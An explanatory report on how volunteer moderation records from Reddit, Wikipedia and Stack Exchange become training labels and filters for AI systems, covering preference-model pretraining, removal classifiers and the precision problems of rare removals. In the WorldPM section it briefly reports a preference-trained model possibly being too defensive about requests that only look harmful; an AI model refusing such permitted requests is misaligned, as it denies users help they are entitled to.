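# Volunteer Moderation Decisions as Ground Truth for AI Training

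## How volunteer moderation works and what records it leaves

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and edits may stay on a website. Unpaid users do most of this work in Reddit's many thousands of discussion communities, on Wikipedia, and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The sites' databases record their decisions, such as hiding a comment, restoring a paragraph or closing a question. AI developers use these records as training data, assuming that a volunteer who removed a comment has in effect marked it as bad. Whether that assumption holds depends on why the volunteer removed the comment.

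### Who moderates

Facebook and TikTok moderate centrally, using large-scale automated flagging and contracted professionals who apply one set of standards across the whole platform (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025, *Think about it like you're a firefighter*). Reddit and the chat service Discord leave much of the moderation to members of each community. These members write local rules, configure their own automatic filters and decide cases by the community's customs, while also taking part as ordinary users.

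A community on Reddit is called a "subreddit", and its name begins with "r/". In a report filed in California for the last quarter of 2023, Reddit explains that its employees, called "admins", enforce a Content Policy that covers every subreddit and prohibits such things as hate and harassment. Each subreddit's moderators also write and enforce their own rules. A history forum, for example, may require sources. Reddit says that moderators carry out most community moderation actions without the company's involvement.

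Ordinary members judge posts and comments by upvoting or downvoting them, and Reddit uses the balance of votes to rank what people see. Voting is separate from moderation, so a comment with fifty downvotes sinks down the page but stays on the site until somebody removes it.

Wikipedia has a flatter arrangement, in which almost any editor can undo almost any other editor's work. Editors choose volunteer administrators, who can also delete pages and block accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation is the non-profit that owns and operates the servers. According to *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020), its paid staff make editorial decisions about content only in rare cases, such as material that violates US law.

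On Stack Exchange, users gain moderation powers as they earn reputation, a points total that grows mainly when others vote for their questions and answers. Past certain thresholds, a user may edit other people's posts, vote to close a question, or vote to delete one. Each established site also elects a few moderators who can close or delete posts on their own. Stack Exchange relies more on votes than Reddit does because its purpose is to bring the best answer to the top. The person who asked a question can also mark one answer as accepted.

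### The path of a Reddit comment

Take an invented example. In a subreddit for home bakers, somebody asks why their sourdough keeps collapsing, and another user replies: "Just buy a loaf, you muppet." Reddit stores the text with the author's username, the time and the comment's place in the thread, and shows all of these to readers. (Readers increasingly means people with accounts: Reddit is restricting access for those who do not log in, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, reported in August.)

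AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based bot, checks the comment almost at once for keywords and patterns that the subreddit's moderators have set. Bots like it take a large share of all moderation actions. AutoModerator can flag a comment and leave it up, or hide it. Suppose the bakers' moderators once put "muppet" on a list of insults to hide. The bot hides the reply, and other readers see "[removed]" in place of the text.

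That action produces the first entry in the moderation log, the record of every action by a community's moderators. In *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, Samory (2021) lists an entry's contents as the type of action, the moderator who took it, the content or user it affected, and the reason. Reddit keeps entries for 90 days, and nobody can edit them. Normally only the subreddit's moderators can read them, though some communities publish theirs through a bot. If no rule had matched the baker's reply, AutoModerator would have left no entry.

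Since August 2026, moderators of newly created subreddits have been able to turn on a second kind of automatic check, Rules Hub. It uses a large language model to judge whether a comment violates the intent of a rule, whereas AutoModerator looks for particular words. Moderators still write the rules. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) explains that they also choose whether the tool sends a matching comment to human reviewers, filters it, or removes it with no human involved.

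Human review happens mostly in the moderation queue, or "modqueue", which collects items reported by users, caught by AutoModerator's rules, or flagged by Reddit's platform-wide spam detection. Moderators can also act on comments they find while reading the subreddit, but comments that AutoModerator has hidden are hard to find outside the queue. How much a moderator sees before deciding depends on the software. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan describe a newer desktop version that opens panels with the surrounding discussion and the author's history in the subreddit, an older version that shows little beyond the comment, its author, its score and the number of reports, and a phone app in which moderators approve or remove with a swipe. The log entry looks much the same whichever interface the moderator used.

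The first moderator to open the baker's reply takes it for friendly teasing and approves it. According to PRAW's *CommentModeration*, the reference page of a programming library for Reddit, an approval reverses the removal, resets the report count to zero, stores the approver's name and adds a green check mark that only other moderators can see. The log gains a second entry, and ordinary readers can see the comment again. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, class approvals as invisible work because an outsider could detect one only by remembering an earlier "[removed]" in its place, and AutoModerator often removes content before anyone has had a chance to see it.

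Now that the reply is visible again, two users report it as rude. Moderators can see the number of reports and the reasons, but not who sent them. Other readers can't see the reports at all. The reports put the reply back in the queue, but they get no entries of their own in the log because they aren't moderator actions. If the first moderator had chosen to ignore further reports, the count would have kept rising, but the reply would not have returned to the queue.

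A second moderator finds the reply less funny and removes it. When removing it, the moderator can also pick a removal reason, write a note to colleagues, or mark the removal as spam. According to PRAW's documentation, Reddit uses the spam mark to help train the subreddit's spam filter, which is a small example of a moderation decision becoming training data. The moderator may also send the author an explanation, publicly in the thread or by private message. All of these steps are optional, and a removal with no stated reason is just as effective.

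The log now holds three entries for one comment: removed, approved, removed. That makes the comment a disputed case, meaning an item on which at least two moderators, human or bot, made opposite decisions. The moderators may not have quarreled, since they work at different hours and can act on the same item without knowing of each other. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan call this a "collision". Reddit has added live indicators to the newer queue to show who else is working in it.

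Most comments have a much duller history than this. Each ends up in one of four states:

| State of the comment | How it came about | What other readers see | What the moderation log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A moderator or bot hid it from the community | "[removed]" | An entry for the removal |
| Approval | A moderator reviewed it and let it stand | The comment, unmarked | An entry for the approval |
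| Never-reviewed content | No moderator ever recorded a decision on it | The comment, unmarked | Nothing |
| Author deletion | The writer took it down | "[deleted]" | No entry for the deletion |

People outside the moderation team cannot tell an approved comment from one that was never reviewed. "Never reviewed" means only that no review was recorded. A moderator may have read the comment, seen no problem and scrolled on.

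### The path of a Wikipedia edit

When someone changes a date of birth in an English Wikipedia biography, readers generally see the new date as soon as the editor saves it. Halfaker and Geiger put the number of edits at about 142,000 a day in 2020, all published without prior review. Some other language editions, including German, hold back newcomers' edits until an experienced editor approves them. The software adds the new version to the page's history with the time, the editor's account name and any short summary the editor wrote.

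Volunteers known as patrollers review edits after they are made. They watch the stream of recent changes with software that scores each edit and lists the suspicious ones first. A patroller who finds no source for the new date reverts the edit, which means making a new edit that undoes it and restores the previous text. The same history records the revert under the patroller's name, along with any later revert of it by the first editor.

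Anyone can read all of this. The rejected date stays in the old version of the page, where a reader can compare it with the text before and after. Administrators hide a version from public view only in exceptional cases, such as serious privacy violations. When a Reddit comment is removed, however, the public usually sees only a placeholder. Both sites also have gaps in their records of approvals. A patroller who checks an edit on the English Wikipedia and finds it sound will normally move on without leaving a mark in the history.

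People who want a positive signal from Wikipedia therefore tend to look at persistence, which is how much time or how many later edits content survives. If the new date is still there after two hundred more edits to the page, many editors had the chance to change it and did not, though they may not have checked it.

### From a decision to a label

The simplest use of these records is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Developers give it many examples, each paired with a label, the answer the program should give. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test it by comparing its answers on new examples with the labels for those examples. They call the labels they treat as correct in both steps "ground truth", whether or not the labels are accurate. If the labels are wrong in some consistent way, the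 program learns the error, and a test against labels from the same source will count the error as correct.

Researchers have to choose how to turn the log into labels. The baker's reply was removed twice and approved once. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), which uses such a sequence to illustrate disputed cases, takes the last action as ground truth because that decision persisted on the site. Under this rule, the reply counts as a removal. Samory discards comments with contradictory actions to avoid ambiguity, which would exclude the reply from the data. Both rules are defensible, but they produce different training sets from the same events.

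The larger difficulty is that a removal is a proxy label: a recorded event that stands in for the quality one wants to measure. Someone who is building a filter for abusive language wants to know the probability that a comment is harmful given its text, P(harmful | text). Training on removals yields an estimate of P(removed | text). The two agree if moderators remove all harmful comments and nothing else. But a decision to remove can also depend on things outside the text, such as the subreddit, the thread and the author. If the classifier sees only the text, it averages over all of them:

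P(removed | text) = Σ P(removed | text, context) × P(context | text)

where the sum runs over the contexts in which that text occurs. A harmless sentence can get a high score simply because people mostly write it in subreddits that forbid it.

ORES, the Wikipedia scoring service that Halfaker and Geiger describe, had separate classifiers for whether an edit was damaging and whether its author acted in good faith. A newcomer who breaks a table while trying to fix it has made a damaging edit in good faith, and a revert alone is not enough to tell that person from a vandal.

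### What a removal can mean

Moderators may have removed the text because it was harmful, for instance because it insulted or threatened somebody or spread hatred. The second removal of the baker's reply might be a mild example. Most developers of safety filters would like this explanation to be true. If it accounts for most removals, a classifier trained on them should be useful well beyond the subreddit they came from.

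The text may instead have broken a local rule. A baking subreddit might require every answer to include a recipe, for example, and remove "just buy a loaf" because it doesn't have one. That removal is correct for the subreddit but doesn't show whether the same words would be acceptable elsewhere. To identify off-topic comments, a classifier would need the conversation as well as the subreddit, because a careful paragraph about pizza ovens can be relevant in one thread and off topic in the next.

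Other removals have little to do with the wording. Moderators often distrust new accounts and accounts with low karma (Reddit's running total of the votes a user has received), and they can set a bot to remove whatever such accounts post. The bot then removes a friendly, accurate answer about sourdough as well as an advertisement. When an argument breaks out, a moderator may also remove the entire thread, including comments asking everyone to calm down, and the log records each removal.

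The reasons that moderators or bots sometimes gave suggest that all of these are plausible. Alipour and colleagues sorted the reasons in their logs into categories that included hate speech, spam, formatting violations, the age or low karma of the author's account, and reviews of whole conversation threads. They also found removals attributed to a high number of reports, where the bot or moderator seems to have acted on other users' objections, whatever those were.

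Several of these things can be true of one comment, and some removals are mistakes that nobody reversed. A dataset that keeps only the text and the outcome gives all of these removals the same label. So before anyone can say what a model learns from moderators, they have to work out which of these readings the data support, and for what share of removals.

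## How moderation decisions enter AI training

AI developers use removals and reverts from volunteer-run sites. They also treat text there as approved by the community because readers upvoted it, or simply because it was still online when somebody copied it.

A decision signal is one person's or bot's action on one item, such as a removal, an approval or a revert. A vote signal adds up many readers' upvotes and downvotes. A survival signal shows only that the text is still there, perhaps because nobody checked it. The baker's reply, "Just buy a loaf, you muppet", might have twelve upvotes and a removal but remain in an archive that copied the thread between the approval and the second removal. It would then count as good by votes and survival, but bad by the moderators' last decision.

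Accepted answers on Stack Exchange are hard to classify as moderation decisions because the asker, not a moderator, chooses them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) groups accepted answers with removals of Reddit posts as "gatekeeper verdicts" and separates both from votes.

### Preference models

A preference model scores texts and is trained to give the better of two texts the higher score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, a preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To get training pairs for the preference model, developers usually pay people to compare answers, which is expensive. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to reduce the number of paid comparisons by first training the preference model on pairs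 from public websites.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed this step between two others. A language model first learned to predict text in the ordinary way. It then trained as a preference model on millions of pairs from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Reddit. Finally it trained on a much smaller set, typically thousands or tens of thousands of pairs, for a particular task such as judging summaries. The researchers call the middle step "preference model pre-training". Each website needed its own rule for which of two texts was better:

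| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as "better" | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The text that an editor restored after suspected vandalism | Decision |
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score, based on votes and acceptance | Votes, plus the asker's decision |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes | Votes |

For the Wikipedia pairs, the researchers searched edit histories for reverts whose summaries mentioned suspected vandalism. For each section that had changed, they paired the text before the revert with the text after it and marked the restored text as better. Of the three sources, this is the closest to a moderation label, and it is fairly clean because the editor had given a reason. But the researchers also removed citations, hyperlinks and reference sections. If a patroller reverted a new date of birth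 because it had no source, the training pair contained two dates and no source for either.

On Stack Exchange, an answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. The researchers paired only answers with different scores. An unaccepted answer with seven upvotes could not be paired with an accepted answer with three, because both scored 3. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes could not be paired either if neither was accepted, because both scored 7. Since the score combines votes and acceptance, the finished pair does not show which of them put an answer ahead.

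The researchers took the Reddit pairs from fifty subreddits they believed had the best data, including r/science, r/AskHistorians and r/relationship_advice. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behavior, because it overlapped with one of their tests. Each pair was two versions of a thread that differed only in the last comment, and the version whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better.

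Askell and colleagues dropped comments by bots and "deleted" comments, without saying whether the second group included removals by moderators. This usually makes no difference, because a removed comment has no public text left to rank. The pairs therefore compare comments that moderators had left up. A low score from the resulting model means that a comment resembles those that were less popular than another permitted comment, not that a moderator would remove it. An archive might have copied a few comments before moderators removed them, but those would enter the data with their votes and no record of the removal.

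### One vandalism pair, with numbers

Training needs a quantity, called the loss, that is large when the model ranks a pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. Askell and colleagues use

L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

where r_good and r_bad are the model's scores for the two texts and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a Wikipedia article contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932". A visitor adds "and smells of cheese", and a patroller reverts the edit as suspected vandalism. Early in training, the model might give the restored sentence a score of 0.3 and the vandalized one 0.9. The difference r_bad − r_good is 0.6, so the loss is log(1 + e^0.6), or about 1.04, and the model gives the restored sentence a 35% chance of being the better one. Training then adjusts the model to raise the first score and lower the second. After many such pairs, the scores might be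 1.5 and −0.5. The loss is then log(1 + e^−2), or about 0.13, and the probability has risen to 88%.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 10.3 and 10.9 would have given the same loss as 0.3 and 0.9, so the pair carries no information about whether the restored text is good in itself. A dull and inaccurate paragraph is still better than the same paragraph with an irrelevant remark added.

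Under this formula, a mistaken label also does the most damage where the model had been most confident of the right answer. If the visitor had corrected the year and the patroller had taken the correction for vandalism, a model that already scored the correct year 2 points higher would incur a loss of about 2.13, and training would push it toward the wrong year. The push would be nearly twice as strong as for a pair that the model scored equally (0.88 against 0.5 per unit of score).

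Askell and colleagues got better results when they turned each pair into two comparisons before applying the formula. Each comparison was between two copies of the same text, one marked GOOD and the other BAD. They trained the model to score the restored sentence higher when it was marked GOOD and the vandalized sentence higher when it was marked BAD. Compared with training on the original rankings, this raised average accuracy after the final step by about 5 percentage points when that step used 500 pairs and by about 2 points when it used 5,000.

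The new labels are reasonable enough for vandalism, but they change the meaning of the Reddit data. A comment with 50 upvotes is labeled BAD if the other comment in its pair has 80, even though readers liked it and it was still on the site.

The researchers think that the original rankings did worse because a ranking learned from a website may conflict with the one needed later, and the model then has to unlearn it. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in an arbitrary order. Some models trained first on a scrambled version of the order and then on the correct one. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the models needed afterward, and beyond a certain point they did worse than a model that had skipped the first step. The experiment used no human judgments, but it suggests that pretraining on a community's preferences can be worse than skipping that step if those preferences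 differ enough from the ones a developer wants.

### What the pretraining gained

Askell and colleagues measured the gains on seven tasks: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a description, and answering five sets of questions about ethics. They plot the gains from each website for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, but do not give the numbers in the text. Pretraining on Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, Reddit, or a mixture of all three (about 70% Stack Exchange) helped this model learn from fewer task-specific pairs. With 500 task-specific pairs, the mixture helped models with more than about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit to large models was smaller.

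This is not evidence that the volunteers judged correctly. In another experiment, the researchers kept the more upvoted Reddit comment in each pair and replaced the other with text from a language model. Pretraining on these pairs worked somewhat better for judging summaries and much better for choosing continuations, with mixed results on ethics. The researchers suspect the improvements occurred because the first two tasks themselves contain machine-written text. Even so, the less popular comment could be replaced, so much of the benefit may have come from practice at comparing texts, regardless of what Reddit's users thought of that comment. None of the seven tasks tested whether the model could recognize content a moderator would remove.

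Later work on this method has used votes but not reverts. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Alibaba's AI group Qwen, sampled two replies to the same post and marked the one with more net votes as better. They first trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora. On a benchmark of choices people made between chatbot answers, the Stack Exchange model agreed with those people 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The Stack Exchange model also scored highest on the other four benchmarks. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well as one trained on the whole network, so Stack Exchange's advantage can't be due to its range of topics.

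The team then trained larger models on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. One correctly picked the more upvoted answer in about 82% of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% of pairs where it was shorter. Its accuracy on the latter pairs rose as training went on. More votes also made the models better at spotting factual errors and irrelevant answers, but not at predicting people's subjective preferences.

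Qwen has used the result in its internal training. Wang and colleagues used a preference model that had started from the Stack Exchange votes to train a language model, which beat the comparison model on all five of the company's own tests. Its creative writing score, for instance, rose from 73.5 to 78.1.

When the team adapted the 72-billion-parameter version to three sets of human preference data, however, the results on safety tests were mixed, and some got worse. The team suggests the model may be too defensive about requests that only look harmful. Another possible explanation, which the team did not test, is that moderators had already removed the worst answers, so the votes contained few examples of them.

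### Classifiers that predict removals

In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) used 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits to train classifiers that predict removals. They saved the comments as they appeared and later checked which had been removed by a moderator and which had been deleted by their author. Moderators had removed just under 2% of the English comments. Comments that were still up counted as "retained", whether or not a moderator had ever looked at them.

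Researchers also train models on reverts. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect vandalism from reverts on Wikidata, a database that is a sister project of Wikipedia. The training data excluded edit wars and edits that people reverted themselves.

### Pretraining text and quality filters

General language models are first pretrained to predict the next word across trillions of words. This stage needs no labels, so moderation affects it mainly by changing which text is available for training.

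*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes Wikipedia and other wikis, but only the most recent version of each Wikipedia page. Its documentation gives community moderation and citation requirements as reasons why wiki text is often informative and well structured. But the training data contains only the text that survived moderation, not the decisions behind it. A biography, for example, includes the surviving date of birth but doesn't show whether anyone disputed or checked it.

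Occasionally a moderation decision enters the data as ordinary text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on how to choose training data, compares tools for extracting text from web pages and shows their output for a Stack Exchange page about hyphens and dashes. Five users had closed the question as a duplicate. One tool keeps the closure notice with all five usernames, while another keeps only the explanation that somebody had asked the question before. A model trained on either version learns to predict the notice's wording but does not learn to treat the question as a bad example.

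Other datasets include only posts with a minimum number of votes. Olmo 2 is an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a late stage of its training included 1.26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Stack Exchange. The developers kept only questions that had at least three votes and an accepted answer with at least five. They used a public copy of the site made on September 30, 2024, so an answer also had to still be on the site that day. These criteria helped determine which text was included, but the model was trained only on the text.

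The next model in the series also used Reddit. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a source named "Reddit To Flashcards", synthetic question-and-answer text that makes up 5.9% of a 100-billion-token mixture. When a developer turns threads into new text like this, votes and removals can affect that text only by influencing which threads and comments are used.

OpenAI built WebText, the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used the votes on their posts to decide which links to keep. Voters may have been reacting to a post's title, or to how well it suited the subreddit, as much as to the linked page. Moderators also had some influence, since a link they removed early had little chance to gather votes.

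Other filters later used OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText, as a standard of good writing. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, describes two of them. The filter for the Pile, a public training set, learned to distinguish OpenWebText from a general crawl of the web. The filter for Google's PaLM model did the same with a combination of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books. Both filters gave higher scores to pages that resembled the good examples, even if nobody had posted those pages on Reddit.

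DataComp-LM's own filter works on this principle, with different examples. Its developers took posts from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations, if they had at least three comments and a score of zero or more. They joined each question to its highest-scoring answer if that answer scored at least 5, choosing the longest in a tie. These texts and 100,000 machine-written examples from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection made up 200,000 positive examples. The negative examples were 200,000 random web pages. The developers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by their single words and pairs of neighboring words. They then used it to score every page in their web collection and kept the top 10%.

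A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the pages the filter selected scored 41.0 on the project's main measure, which covers 22 tests, compared with 35.7 when the positive examples came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2, a later version of OpenWebText. The comparison does not show how much the votes contributed, because it did not test the Reddit answers separately from the machine-written examples. Still, the people who upvoted those answers helped decide which tenth of a huge collection of web pages the model was trained on, without having seen the pages. The subreddit's moderators also influenced the selection, because an answer they had removed could not become an example.

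This filter has spread beyond the original project. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses it alongside a second filter of its own, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it as a method that scales well and gives strong results. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports a weakness in a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples. The paper examined pages that the classifier had given a 0% chance of being high quality and found that many were well written and informative. It suggests that the classifier may have learned to mark down news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form. If so, the filter learned partly to select for the format of the explanations that readers had upvoted, not just their clarity.

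### What developers disclose

Of the language-model datasets above, only Anthropic's Wikipedia pairs from 2021 take their labels from volunteers' decisions to remove or undo something. The others rely on votes, acceptance or survival. This pattern may not hold for the most widely used assistants, whose developers publish much less about their data.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a rule the EU has enforced since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the template for this summary, in which providers name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. Readers can learn from this list that a company took text from Reddit or Wikipedia, but not whether it used votes to select pages or removals as labels.

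Many of the summaries are also vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading them, and AIAL, a research group, publishes the grades in *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL has found 80 summaries but could not find one for 46 other models that it believes need one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+, while the summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, received an A and an A+. A poor grade means that a summary gives outsiders less information, not that the company trains on moderation decisions.

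Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as listing its data sources as public web pages, paid contractors, users who have opted in, and data it generates itself. These categories are too general to show whether Anthropic still uses anything like its 2021 method. The company also says its crawler does not open pages that require a password or sign-in. That would keep the crawler out of most of Reddit's moderation logs, but not out of Wikipedia's edit histories. A developer that licenses data directly from a website might receive records that no crawler can reach, depending on the terms of the deal.

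## Which rules a removal enforces

Developers who train on removals usually know that a moderator took a comment down, but not why. Several research groups have tried to infer the rule from the removed text. They distinguish rules, which moderators write down, from norms, which moderators enforce whether or not they are written. The distinction matters because about half of all subreddits had no written rules, as Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues noted in *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018).

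### Norms that communities share

Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected 4.6 million comments that moderators removed between May 2016 and March 2017. They discarded about a million replies to other removed comments, because moderators often take down a whole branch of a thread along with the comment that started it. They also dropped subreddits that had few removals or were not in English. This left 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits.

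The researchers then trained one classifier for each of 100 subreddits, using comments that the subreddit's moderators had removed and an equal number that were still up. They ran every classifier on all 2.8 million comments, so each comment received 100 predictions. For example, if moderators had removed a comment from r/nba, the r/science classifier predicted whether r/science's moderators would have removed it too.

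The researchers inferred near-universal norms, which they call "macro norms", from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted would be removed. To find narrower norms, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions. This produced six groups of 3 to 43 subreddits, plus four subreddits that resembled no others. For each group and each of the four single subreddits, they selected comments that its own classifiers would remove and most others would keep. They used these comments to identify "meso norms" for the groups and "micro norms" for the single subreddits. Software sorted the comments into topics, and three people read ten comments from each topic and named the norm those comments seemed to break.

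| Level | Norms found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Macro (nearly all subreddits) | 8 | Racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, links to pornography, abuse or criticism of moderators |
| Meso (groups of subreddits) | 21 | Comments that only say thanks, personal anecdotes, promotional links, jokes in a group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians |
| Micro (one subreddit) | 15 | High-school science on r/askscience, guesses about other people's motives on r/BlackPeopleTwitter |

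The developer of a safety filter would want a model to learn most of the macro norms, but the meso norms are less suitable. Two groups, totaling 21 subreddits, had a norm against comments like "thank you so much for sharing this", probably because such comments add nothing for other readers. A model trained on those removals without data on which subreddit they came from could learn to penalize politeness.

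Some serious offenses also appear only as meso norms. Hostility toward Muslims and immigrants was distinctive of three subreddits: r/videos, r/OldSchoolCool and r/gifs. Moderators elsewhere may also have prohibited it. A classifier cannot learn a norm that nobody in its subreddit has broken, and these classifiers, which relied on words and short phrases, may have missed hostility expressed without slurs. One of the example comments includes the complaint that "the country has to import rubbish from other countries".

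The counts of 8, 21 and 15 are numbers of norms, not shares of removals, so the eight macro norms could account for most removals or very few. The evidence also consists of predictions from classifiers that were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score of 71.4%. (F1 combines the share of removals that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) For 32 of the 100 topics, the three readers could not work out which norm the comments had broken. They saw the comments without the surrounding conversation. They also couldn't separate removals by people from removals by AutoModerator, so some of the "norms" may be little more than a list of banned words.

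The overlap between communities has still proved useful. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes Crossmod, a tool trained on data from 100 subreddits that can detect violations of macro norms even in communities with no moderation history.

### How many removals concern offensive language

To estimate how many removals in their Reddit data were about offensiveness, Ye and colleagues labeled 1,238 comments by hand, about two-thirds of them removed. Offensive language was only somewhat more common among the removed comments (28%) than among those still up (20%).

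Some of the removed comments look harmless. One, from r/halo, began "i was disappointed when i got the halo console". Another, from r/minecraft, recommended an Instagram account that offered technical help. The researchers suspect that moderators removed the first for criticizing a product the subreddit supports and the second for self-promotion, but they couldn't check this because they had no stated reasons for the removals.

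They also tested how well existing detectors of offensive language predict removals. The best detector had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers) of 79% at finding offensive Reddit comments, but 48% at predicting which comments moderators had removed. In a sample of 1,000 removed comments, the detectors together caught about 18%, a classifier trained on removals caught about 49%, and 48% were caught by neither.

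That last group may include moderators' mistakes, as well as comments whose problem lay in the conversation or the author's history, which the classifiers didn't see. Ye and colleagues call the labels noisy, and they found errors in the other direction too. Both kinds of classifier flagged about 4% of the comments that were still up, including "oh my god you're pathetic lmao". The researchers attribute these to moderators' biases, but they had no record of whether a moderator had ever seen the comments.

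The NormVio dataset gives a different impression. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) introduced it as a set of 51,000 conversations, labeled by which of nine categories of rule somebody had broken. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the figure that 70% of violations are of widely recognized kinds, such as incivility, hate speech and spam. The two findings can both be true. Spam is widely recognized as a violation without being offensive, and NormVio relies on comments in which moderators explained a removal, which they do in only a few communities. Moderators may also explain some kinds of removal more often than others.

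The mix also depends on the subreddit. Ye and colleagues asked three people to match comments removed from a subreddit about stocks to that subreddit's rules. Of the 111 comments kept for analysis, 54 lacked context, 36 were uncivil, and 21 were spam or self-promotion. A simple classifier often predicted the rule correctly from the text, with F1 scores of 81% for incivility, 77% for missing context and 62% for spam. But the three readers agreed most on these comments, so the average removal is probably harder to classify.

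### Why most flags are wrong when removals are rare

When moderators remove only about 2% of comments, as in Ye and colleagues' English data, a classifier's accuracy looks much better than it is.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the comments that moderators would remove (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90% of the others (its specificity). Out of 10,000 comments, moderators would remove 200, and the classifier flags 180 of these. But it also flags 10% of the other 9,800 comments, which is 980. Only 180 of its 1,160 flags are correct, or about 16%. In general,

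share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

where r is the share of comments that moderators remove. This share of correct flags is called precision, and it changes a great deal with r even though the classifier stays the same:

| Share of comments removed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.23% (the French subreddits in Ye and colleagues' data) | 2% |
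| 2% | 16% |
| 5% (Kim and colleagues' estimate for Reddit) | 32% |
| 21.7% (the subreddit with the highest rate in Ye and colleagues' data) | 71% |
| 50% (a test set with equal numbers of each) | 90% |

The last row matters because researchers often test classifiers on balanced sets. Chandrasekharan and colleagues did this and acknowledged that it does not match real conditions. Their average classifier had an F1 score of 71.4%. If it made both kinds of error equally often, its sensitivity and specificity would also be 71.4%, and on a subreddit where moderators remove 2% of comments, about 5% of its flags would be correct.

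At a 2% removal rate, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98.2% for half its flags to be correct. This calculation assumes that moderators would keep every comment still up. If they missed some bad comments, a few of the flags counted as wrong would be right.

Training on the natural mix of comments causes the opposite problem. A program that never removed anything would be right about 98% of the time on the English test data but have a macro-F1 score of 49.5%. When Ye and colleagues trained on the natural mix, their classifiers scored between 49.5% and 49.7%, so they apparently flagged almost nothing. The best classifier still ranked comments better than chance. Its AUC was 0.67, meaning that a randomly chosen removed comment had a 67% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen retained one, compared with 50% for guessing. AUC does not depend on how rare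 removals are, which makes it useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many comments a model would wrongly flag.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A classifier that predicts removals must have learned some of the moderators' criteria, but it does not present them in a readable form. Kim and colleagues built one that does. They trained a separate model for each subreddit, using the removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected and comments that were still up.

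During training, they split every comment at random into two pieces. "Just buy a loaf, you muppet" might become "you muppet" and "Just buy a loaf". The model scores each piece without seeing the other, and the sum of the two scores has to predict whether moderators removed the whole comment:

P(removed) = softmax(score(piece 1) + score(piece 2))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. Since some of the pieces are short, the model is trained to score short phrases. After training, the researchers gave it many thousands of phrases of one to nine words, each on its own, and got a number between 0 and 1 for each. They put the results in a table with a column for each subreddit.

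The word "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics but 0.56 on average, because r/politics users accused one another of being Russian spies. "Tesla" scored 0.84 in r/Games and 0.49 on average. Place names such as "Utah" also scored unusually high in r/Games, which the researchers interpret as strict enforcement of its ban on off-topic comments. They also found that r/Games moderators had often removed comments criticizing game companies, which one would not expect from a rule to "be civil" or a ban on low-quality comments.

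Even the common norm against personal attacks varied. Direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84 across subreddits, while intrusive advice averaged 0.57. One subreddit was much more tolerant of intrusive advice than its scores for other attacks would suggest, perhaps because people go there for advice.

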